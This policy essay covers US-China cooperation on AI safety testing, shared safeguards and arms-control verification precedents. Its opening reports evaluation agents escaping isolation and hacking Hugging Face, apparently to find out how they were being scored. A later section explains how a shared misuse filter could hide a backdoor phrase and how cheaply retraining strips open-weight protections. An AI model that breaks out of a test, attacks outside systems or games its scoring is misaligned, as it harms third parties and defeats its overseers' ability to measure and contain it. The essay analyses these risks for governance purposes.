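A joint test of hacking ability could cause harm that neither government intends. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them, which suggests that the test itself prompted the break-in.

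According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

If this had been a Chinese test of an American model, with a Chinese bank as the victim, a week of uncertainty could have been dangerous. An essay on the website of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. They might be especially suspicious after a joint exercise, because each side would know the other had been studying how well the model could hack.

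The incident also weakens a 2025 assessment by Bucknall and colleagues. They rated the opportunities for harm in evaluations as minimal to moderate, partly because they thought it unlikely that a dishonest rival could misuse a model completely undetected. In July 2026 a single company ran the test, and the attack did not require anyone to be dishonest. The victim reported it before the company knew that its agents were responsible.

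Governments should therefore agree on containment before a joint test starts. At a minimum, the test network would need to be physically separate from the internet, and each side would need to be able to stop the test immediately without asking the other. Each should also keep its own logs where the agents cannot reach them. The two sides would also need a way to warn each other, and the United States and China may soon have one. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that, after talks in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed on an "incident line" for AI safety incidents.

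Liability is harder to settle. Bessent says OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and he wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. That rule is clear when one company builds the model, writes the test and runs the computers. In a joint exercise, an American company might build the model, Chinese experts write the tasks, and a third country host the machines. If only the developer were liable, no company would volunteer its model, and the other parties would have less reason to be careful.

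A fairer rule might make whoever controls the test network pay for damage outside it, unless another party broke the agreed procedure. Both sides would then need logs they trust to establish who did what. Victims in other countries should not have to wait for that question to be resolved. The two governments could pay into a joint fund beforehand, compensate victims from it and settle their shares later.

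### How much to exchange now

Sheehan (2026) studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he argues for technical exchange as part of an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would still tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

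The principle is sensible, but the numbers are only an illustration. Nobody can measure safety and capability on the same scale, and officials from competing agencies would probably estimate them very differently. If direct exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their general approaches to testing instead.

He does not expect either government to trust the other. He hopes that American experts who question Chinese experts about a risk will be able to tell whether their counterparts have thought about it seriously, and vice versa. This seems right, since it is hard to bluff through a detailed technical conversation, but a country can understand a danger well and still decide to accept it.

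MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action, so their support isn't independent of his. They want regular meetings at which technical experts from the American and Chinese governments share testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and ways to reduce risks. Neither side would have to give anything in return. They would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, which rules out joint red teaming of the best American models for now. They would also leave out export controls and any pressure on China to abandon open-source models, though the experts could discuss how to make such models safer.

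RAND's January 2025 commentary is more cautious. It agrees that the United States should get to know Chinese experts now, because cooperation in a crisis may depend on earlier contact. But it considers non-technical subjects safer to discuss, such as incident reporting, risk management and the level of danger at which developers should stop. It also notes that safer models are more useful, so China might put more reliable AI into weapons and other critical systems sooner.

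The strongest objection to RAND's caution is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is plausible for a method that makes a model much better at hacking, but less so for the design of a scoring program or a rule about how many times to repeat a test, which give a rival hardly any advantage. The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about which methods are sensitive, and governments could decide this one method at a time.

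RAND also expected the United States to learn from China, whose AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. Sheehan sees lessons in the rules China has introduced over the past four years, which require developers to register their models and have them tested. Chinese academics who met Western colleagues in Venice identified verification as a promising subject for joint research. The refused request for access to Mythos suggests that at least some Chinese institutions would like to go further and test American models themselves, although access would also have helped them find flaws in Chinese software.

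Other American proposals focus on preparing for cooperation that is not yet politically possible. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Countries with national AI institutes would meanwhile develop the technical capacity to verify. Even planning has drawn the objection that it could compromise American security and slow the country's technological progress. That claim appears in Society Speaks' *Contingency frameworks for future U.S.-China cooperation on AI assurance and security* (2026), a web page where visitors vote on claims about such a plan. Plans that commit nobody to act seem unlikely to do much damage if they contain no secret test material.

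The two governments appear to be starting with the lowest level of access. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the coming talks in Shenzhen to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

If that goes well, a joint test of open-weight models on harmless tasks would be a reasonable next step. Each side could download the same file and check its fingerprint, so neither would have to reveal an unreleased model or trust the other to supply the right one. They would learn little about the most dangerous systems. But their engineers could practise running a sealed site, settling a dispute about scores and stopping an agent, and a mistake would not expose either side's secrets.

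## Which technical safeguards could rivals share?

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Americans soon described the idea to the Soviet Union. Advocates of sharing AI safeguards between rivals often cite this as a precedent. The precedent suggests that rivals could already share ways of screening DNA orders, some reports of misuse and written safety standards. They should be more careful with finished filters and with details of how they guard their models.

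### How the Soviet Union heard about the nuclear lock

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy such locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. American officials worried that an ally, a rebellious officer or an invading army might use one of these weapons without U.S. permission.

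Less than three months later, American and Soviet scientists met in England at two of the Pugwash conferences. Brennan, who worked at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives a first-hand account in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963). Over lunch, the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky mentioned a friend who commanded a division and might fire his nuclear weapons without orders if the division was about to be destroyed. Brennan asked Talensky to suppose that the weapons had combination locks and that only a higher authority knew the combinations.

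Talensky and two other senior Soviet participants showed little interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovich studied Brennan's sketch for about half a minute and objected that the remote headquarters would become an attractive target. Brennan replied that a state could protect one or two alternative centres and that some loss of reliability might be worth the added safety, and Artsimovich put the sketch in his pocket.

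The sketch showed a bomb, a lock, a custodian without the combination and a line to a headquarters. Brennan did not say whether Western forces had such locks. The US government was involved at least indirectly, because the defence secretary's office sent the conference copies of a speech on preventing accidental and unauthorised use, and Brennan helped hand them out. In December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the locks.

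*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* instead says that the United States shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s, but "the basic idea" would be more accurate for the contacts Brennan describes. Other accounts date the first American approach to 1971. Both dates could be right if the earlier contacts were informal and the later one was an official offer, but the accounts also disagree about what followed. In one, the Soviets turned the offer down and relied on people watching other people, while in another they developed a similar system. Moscow had some version by the time the Soviet Union collapsed, since the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine depended on locks that Russia controlled. It is unclear whether the American disclosures contributed.

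The disclosure helped the United States because Talensky's friend would have fired at NATO troops. Every lock on a Soviet weapon made that less likely, even if Moscow promised nothing in return. The disclosure also carried little risk because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

Later locks sat deeper inside the weapon, and some could disable it if anyone tampered with them. When China asked for help with locks of its own in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. After 2001 the United States considered helping Pakistan but ran into legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. Pakistan received helicopters, night-vision equipment and training instead.

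### A test for sharing

The history suggests that a safeguard is worth giving to a rival if it lowers a risk both sides share, can be explained without revealing secrets, and adds little to the rival's capability. Brennan's sketch met all three conditions, but Washington judged that it could not give China the help it wanted without revealing secrets.

Rivals share only some AI risks. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion piece for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Castro (2025) notes that a malfunctioning self-driving car in Shenzhen does only local damage, whereas a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone.

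The third condition is a matter of degree. The American armed forces came to accept the locks partly because they could then spread weapons across Europe, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. Locks could have given the Soviet Union the same military benefit. Sheehan accepts a similar trade-off when he recommends sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability.

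The test doesn't show whether the rival will use what it receives. This hardly mattered in 1962, since the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to want control over its generals. It matters more for a safeguard that costs money or annoys customers. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety in exchange for looser American controls on chip exports, because he expects a country that adopts safeguards only as a concession to do it half-heartedly.

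### Filters against biological and chemical misuse

A misuse filter is usually a second AI model that developers train on examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. Leading companies already use such filters, but the filters still miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. If one request in a million is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest, it stops about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

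A filter that stops a Chinese chatbot from helping users make biological weapons protects Americans too, because pathogens can cross borders. But the examples used to train the filter are as sensitive as test questions about weapons, and anyone with a copy of the filter could privately try different wordings until one got through. Rivals could instead share methods for writing training examples, measuring errors and reducing costs.

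A government could retrain a filter to block political speech. This is a serious objection to giving the technology to some countries, but it is weaker for China. Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were already designed to protect its controls on online information.

### Open-weight models that resist retraining

Filters and refusals do little to restrain someone who has downloaded a model and can alter it, so researchers are trying to build protection into the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Another is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the parameters to make later retraining less effective.

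Neither filtering training data nor training against simulated attacks is a mature safeguard. A user can give a model the documents that were filtered out, and training against simulated attacks may not protect against an attack that nobody simulated. Even a fairly strong defence can take little compute to overcome. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters keeps its protection until someone retrains it on 300 million tokens. By the usual formula, the retraining takes 6 × 7 billion × 300 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in roughly nine hours. That is about 1/8,000 of the MIRI draft's limit on further training, so compute monitoring would not detect it.

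This is nevertheless a good subject for joint research. Castro proposes cooperating on it, and the United States has a direct interest because so many Chinese models are open-weight. The methods add little capability, and each side could draw up its own list of material to remove, which is the main secret.

### Protecting weights against theft

Developers protect model weights by encrypting them, limiting which employees can reach them and restricting how much data can leave the building. They can also keep the encryption keys in hardware security modules, devices built to resist tampering. Each of these tools is mature on its own, but probably no company could keep out a determined state for long.

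Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards while keeping their own defences confidential. The standards might cover encryption methods for very large models, connections between security modules and AI systems, and ways for a third party to check a developer's security without seeing the weights. Countries have already written common standards for encryption equipment through the International Organization for Standardization.

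Sharing safeguards is difficult because the United States and China have only some risks in common. Both governments want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but each may also want its own spies to steal the other's models. American companies have more unreleased models to protect, while a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft. General standards seem worth sharing, but neither side is likely to help the other find weaknesses in its defences.

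### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before shipping, a company can compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask the customer to explain any match. This makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon, whichever model gave the advice and whether or not its safeguards worked.

Screening DNA orders is the most mature of these safeguards. Many large suppliers have done it for years, and free software is available. But some companies do not screen, and customers can avoid suppliers by making DNA on machines in their own laboratories. AI tools that design proteins also make it harder to recognise a dangerous sequence by its resemblance to a known one, so the screening software needs regular updates.

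A public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker, and a foreign screening service might learn what a company's customers are developing. SecureDNA, a free system that American, European and Chinese researchers helped design, addresses both problems by using cryptography to compare orders with the list without revealing either to the other party. A state could still misuse a joint list by adding harmless sequences to slow down a rival's biotechnology industry, so both states would need to agree on additions. Screening adds nothing to a rival's AI capability and passes the test more clearly than any other safeguard.

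### Exchanging reports of misuse and flaws

Castro would begin with shared incident tracking and vulnerability reporting. If a model produced malicious code, for example, researchers would document the event and compare it with failures elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues explain that governments would first need a common definition of an AI incident. They would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported and who receives which details. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private.

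Castro claims that none of the cooperation he proposes requires trust. That is too optimistic for reports of unfixed flaws, because the recipient could use a flaw before the developer repaired it. The Chinese and American governments each have good reason to suspect the other. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for their own use.

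A safer arrangement would send details of a flaw to the affected developer first, and to the other government only after the developer has fixed it. Reports of misuse could describe the methods but leave out users' names and conversations. Neither precaution helps much with an open-weight model, because a fix does not reach copies people have already downloaded.

### Writing shared safety protocols

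Protocols are easy to share because both sides can write them from what they already know. Both sides can also build on existing documents. Many Western developers have published safety frameworks, and Bucknall and colleagues report that several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments from a think tank under China's industry ministry.

Shared standards are most likely to be misused for commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have used a World Trade Organization agreement, which requires countries to use international standards, to justify making foreign companies follow standards that favour those actors. They regard this as an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

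### Checking that a safeguard stays in place

| Safeguard | How a rival could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Send test prompts from ordinary accounts | Versions for soldiers, spies or company staff |
| Resistance to retraining | Download the model and try to retrain it | New attacks and unreleased models |
| Protection of weights | Have a third party audit the security | Disloyal employees and unknown flaws |
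| DNA screening | Place supervised test orders | Suppliers outside the scheme and private machines |
| Incident reports | Compare them with reports from victims and the press | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
| Safety protocol | Ask for test records and repeat some tests | Models that the developer never declared |

Sampled tests work best for public services. Suppose that a service rejects 95 per cent of an agreed type of prompt with its filter on, and that the model alone refuses 60 per cent. Testers send 20 prompts and conclude that the filter is on if the service rejects at least 17. They would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, whether the filter was on or off. Repeating the test at a random moment each week for a year would give them about a 93 per cent chance of catching a filter that was off 5 per cent of the time.

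Testers need varied prompts and accounts that the service's owner doesn't recognise. Such accounts are hard to get between the US and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and Chinese services generally require real-name registration. Testers might have to work through third countries, where the service could have different settings.

Attestation could extend the check to private services. A chip would sign a statement that the agreed filter was loaded, though neither government yet has good reason to trust such a statement from the other's hardware. The statement also wouldn't show that the service obeyed the filter, but an audit could. The owner would commit to one version of the filter, and trusted machines would later rerun it on randomly chosen conversations. If the filter blocked an answer in the rerun but fingerprints from the network taps showed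 that the answer had left the building, the owner must have ignored the filter.

Until engineers build a complete system for such audits, a state could check public filters and DNA suppliers reasonably well but would have to rely on intelligence to check most other safeguards.

### What open-weight release leaves to check

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, so there is no single service to test. The developer cannot recall the copies, and nobody can make users run a filter. A fingerprint can confirm that a file is the official release, but it can't show what users did to the file afterwards. Attestation and audits cover only computers whose owners agree to them.

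Open release lets a rival examine the model without the developer's permission, retrain its own copy as aggressively as it likes and measure how long the protection lasts. But the result is useful only if it comes before publication, so an agreement could require developers to give testers early access and to withhold the weights if the protection fails. Chinese companies that compete by releasing models quickly would probably resist a long delay.

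Governments could also require filters at the cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers. This would restrict people who lack the chips to run a large model themselves, but not a state or a well-funded group. Against those who can run the model themselves, protection has to come from outside it, for example from DNA screening and from fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

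### Backdoors and blueprints

Pakistan's fear of a kill switch applies to AI safeguards too. A shared filter could contain a secret phrase that makes it let any request through, and shared security software could contain a backdoor. Even if the code has not been tampered with, an attacker who studies it may learn how to defeat it.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws in them. This approach also suits ordinary software such as a DNA-screening program, because experts can read its code line by line. It works less well for a trained filter, because nobody can reliably read a neural network's parameters and rule out a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

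Rivals can avoid most of this danger by sharing a specification instead of code. They would agree on what the filter must block and how many errors it may make, and each country would build its own. Brennan's sketch was a specification, since Soviet engineers would have had to design the lock themselves. A specification can still contain a deliberate weakness, but it is short enough for both sides to study closely. However, each country has to repeat work the other has done, and one country's filter may be much worse than the other's.

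A service that has to satisfy both governments could run two separately built filters and block an answer if either flagged it. A secret phrase that got a request past one filter would work only if the other filter also let the request through. If each filter wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, the pair would block at most 0.2 per cent of them.

Sometimes even a specification would reveal too much. In the early 1970s American scientists helped France with its nuclear locks through what they called negative guidance. The French described their plans, and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong. American and Chinese engineers could discuss filters in the same way, but the side asking for help would have to reveal its own design first. That was easier for France, an American ally, to accept than it would be for China or the United States.

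## What does arms control show about verification between rivals?

Arms control shows that hostile states can check one another for decades if they agree on what to count and where to look. Inspectors have usually done well at declared sites but much worse at hidden ones. Governments have also often taken years to act on what inspectors found. This delay may be the hardest problem for AI, since a forbidden training run can finish within weeks.

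### Bookkeeping for plutonium

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It reports carrying out more than 3,000 checks in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The core of the work is accounting. A plant's operator declares how much material the plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare the records, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. At the end of each period they calculate

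material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If no one has diverted nuclear material from a plant and its instruments are perfect, the amount of material unaccounted for is zero. Inspectors can come close to that with fuel rods, which they can count, but powders and liquids are harder to measure. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms a year.

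The IAEA is looking for much less than that. Its *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Its 2022 glossary sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

The timing of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. The IAEA's glossary gives estimates of 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An earlier edition gives detection goals of one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so inspectors may meet it and still detect some diversions too late.

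An AI agreement could set its numbers the same way. If the significant quantity were the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days, so monthly inspections might be too late for larger clusters. Weekly checks would cover clusters of up to about 4,000 H100s, and daily checks up to about 29,000.

Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium powder, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, but the work they do is, like the powder, hard to measure exactly. Even under favourable assumptions, a power meter on a single chip could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of its capacity. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, whereas the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, has stayed the same for decades.

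### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. About twice a year, inspectors checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors hadn't visited. In June 1991, a team photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

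The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been correct but incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check completeness as well, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report on much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to undeclared places at short notice. Separately, in 1992 the IAEA began asking states for the designs of new plants as soon as they decided to build, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A register of data centres could use the same rule, since construction is easier to observe than computation.

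Wider access helped inspectors find evidence of secret nuclear work in Iran, but only more than 15 years after the work ended. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites that it visited in 2019 and 2020. According to Nonpro Archive (2025), the agency assessed the sites as part of a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The inspectors succeeded only because uranium dust is hard to clean up. A deleted training run leaves no similar residue, so inspectors who arrived years later would probably find nothing unless taps or other equipment had recorded fingerprints of the work at the time.

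The IAEA is a limited precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't oblige them to accept inspections. Each has instead voluntarily offered the agency a list of civilian facilities from which it may choose which to inspect. An AI agreement that opened all large data centres to inspectors would require both countries to accept more than they accept from the IAEA.

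### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound two rivals equally. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists puts the totals at 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk posed a particular problem because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates, day and night, for up to 13 years. They patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railway car large enough to hold an SS-20 and used imaging equipment to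 see the size of the missile inside. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

If one canister in ten had contained an SS-20, eight random openings a year would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first year and a 92 per cent chance over three years. This was enough to supplement the scans, because a handful of smuggled missiles would hardly have changed the military balance.

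American inspectors also carried out at least 452 other inspections under the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also says the gates at Votkinsk and Magna were among the main subjects the two governments' joint commission for disputes dealt with in its first 18 months. The inspections ended on 1 June 2001 but the ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. By 2013, the United States suspected Russia of violating the ban with a new missile, which Russia denied. Continuing the inspections might not have helped, since the Americans at Votkinsk could see only what left the site.

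Harack and colleagues cite the treaty as a case where better verification made new agreements possible. A network tap at the edge of a data centre applies the same principle by checking what leaves without exposing what happens inside. But the valuable result of a computation might be a single sentence, which is much easier to hide than a missile. Gate monitoring would suit chip factories better, because inspectors could count the chips at the exit without learning how they are made. They would have to search small parcels as well as railway cars, though, since dozens of chips fit into a suitcase.

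### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the other's tests from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The correction is necessary because hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic wave, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less of it. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. When the United States exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

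van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount what followed from getting this correction wrong. A panel advising the US Air Force recommended a value about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990 the US government then repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although a series of reviews found no technical basis for the charge.

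American officials also misread the uncertainty. Seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, and the Defense Department warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a cheater could not count on an error in its favour. A 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600. Independent measurements reduce the uncertainty further. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor is

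F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

For K = 2, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5. The same reasoning would apply to power meters and network taps on a data centre, as long as their errors had different causes.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates of nuclear test yields with CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismology. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a test on the other's territory, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The agreement let the two sides use either method, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

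CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140, the yield the Americans had planned. American officials insisted that the test had complied. They were probably right, but the test was a likely violation by the standard they had applied to the Soviet Union.

The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and it entered into force that December, 16 years after the two leaders signed it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the procedures that the scientists developed together made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine think verification was never the main obstacle, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used technical doubts to delay a complete ban. The two accounts can both be true, because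 the experiment answered an objection that had blocked the treaty, whether or not everyone who raised it was sincere.

This is the precedent that AI researchers could most easily copy. The United States and China could each train an agreed, harmless model in one of its own data centres while the other measured the work with its own equipment. Because both would already know what the training involved, they could see how far off the instruments were. The trial would provide the missing measurements of large groups of chips, and it would need no treaty. It would have to be repeated, however, because unlike the rock under Kazakhstan, chips and software change, and a new generation of either could make the old calibration useless.

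### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) lists eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

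The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. The network is planned to have 337 facilities, most of them stations that detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air or radioactive particles. It detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Governments could likewise begin pooling data on chip sales and data centres before they agree on any limits, but they might then go decades without the right to investigate what the monitoring finds.

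### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private industry. By 2023, its inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

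Many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons, so inspectors also visit commercial plants. The OPCW usually plans 241 visits a year, but it reduced this to 200 for 2024 and 2025. Companies can cover sensitive equipment and switch off screens as long as they show their compliance in another way. Data-centre owners could use similar rules. They have more at stake, because a thief could carry away an entire model on a few storage drives.

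The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* explains that the inspection must go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft for AI, by contrast, the council must approve each inspection by consensus. The chemical rule is much better for catching violations by a powerful state.

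No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has accused Iran of violating it and Cuba has accused the United States. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources. The inspectors might also arrive too late and find nothing, which would make a guilty state look innocent, and the accused could respond with a challenge of its own. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. A request would at least have put the procedure to use, although Syria could have emptied the buildings before inspectors arrived. More recently, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development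 Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia of repeated violations, but Britain has not requested a challenge inspection there either.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Inspectors found large undeclared stocks only after President Assad fell in December 2024. Chemical weapons experts from his government helped by telling the OPCW about one location with suspicious items (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026 the inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد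 بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

This work may now stop for lack of money. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full share, and will pause operations in December. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on funding from the same few rich countries, which would also own most of the data centres it inspected. They could weaken it by withholding money, without breaking any rule on AI, so it would be sensible to have members pay into a fund years ahead.

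### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.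 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years. Negotiators worked on a system of inspections for the convention until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose American secrets.

The obvious parallel in AI is an unverifiable promise not to build something dangerous. Biology also resembles AI models more closely than nuclear technology does. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, a small sample is enough to grow a new stock, and a violator can destroy the evidence quickly. These features made inspection hard to design. They also apply to a small team retraining an existing model, but less to large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of power. The Soviet case also supports protecting whistleblowers, because a defector revealed far more than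 satellites had.

### How to inspect an object without seeing it

To confirm that a state is dismantling a real warhead, an inspector has to measure it, but the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the raw measurement, compares it with agreed values and shows only a green or red light. For instance, it might check whether an object contains the right type of plutonium and more than a certain mass of it.

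The owner of the warhead worries that such a box stores secrets, and the inspector worries that it shows green whatever it measures. As with power sensors on chips, the two sides can agree on a simple design and take random copies apart to check them. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that the observed state could inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure it carried only agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. The owner of a data centre could ask for the same rights over a foreign power meter.

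Britain and Norway began working on warhead inspections together in 2007 and built a prototype information barrier. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and Britons playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The exercise showed that a state without nuclear weapons can take part in such an inspection without learning how to build a weapon. It tested the procedures better than it tested resistance to cheating, because the participants were allies and the mock weapon contained no real secrets.

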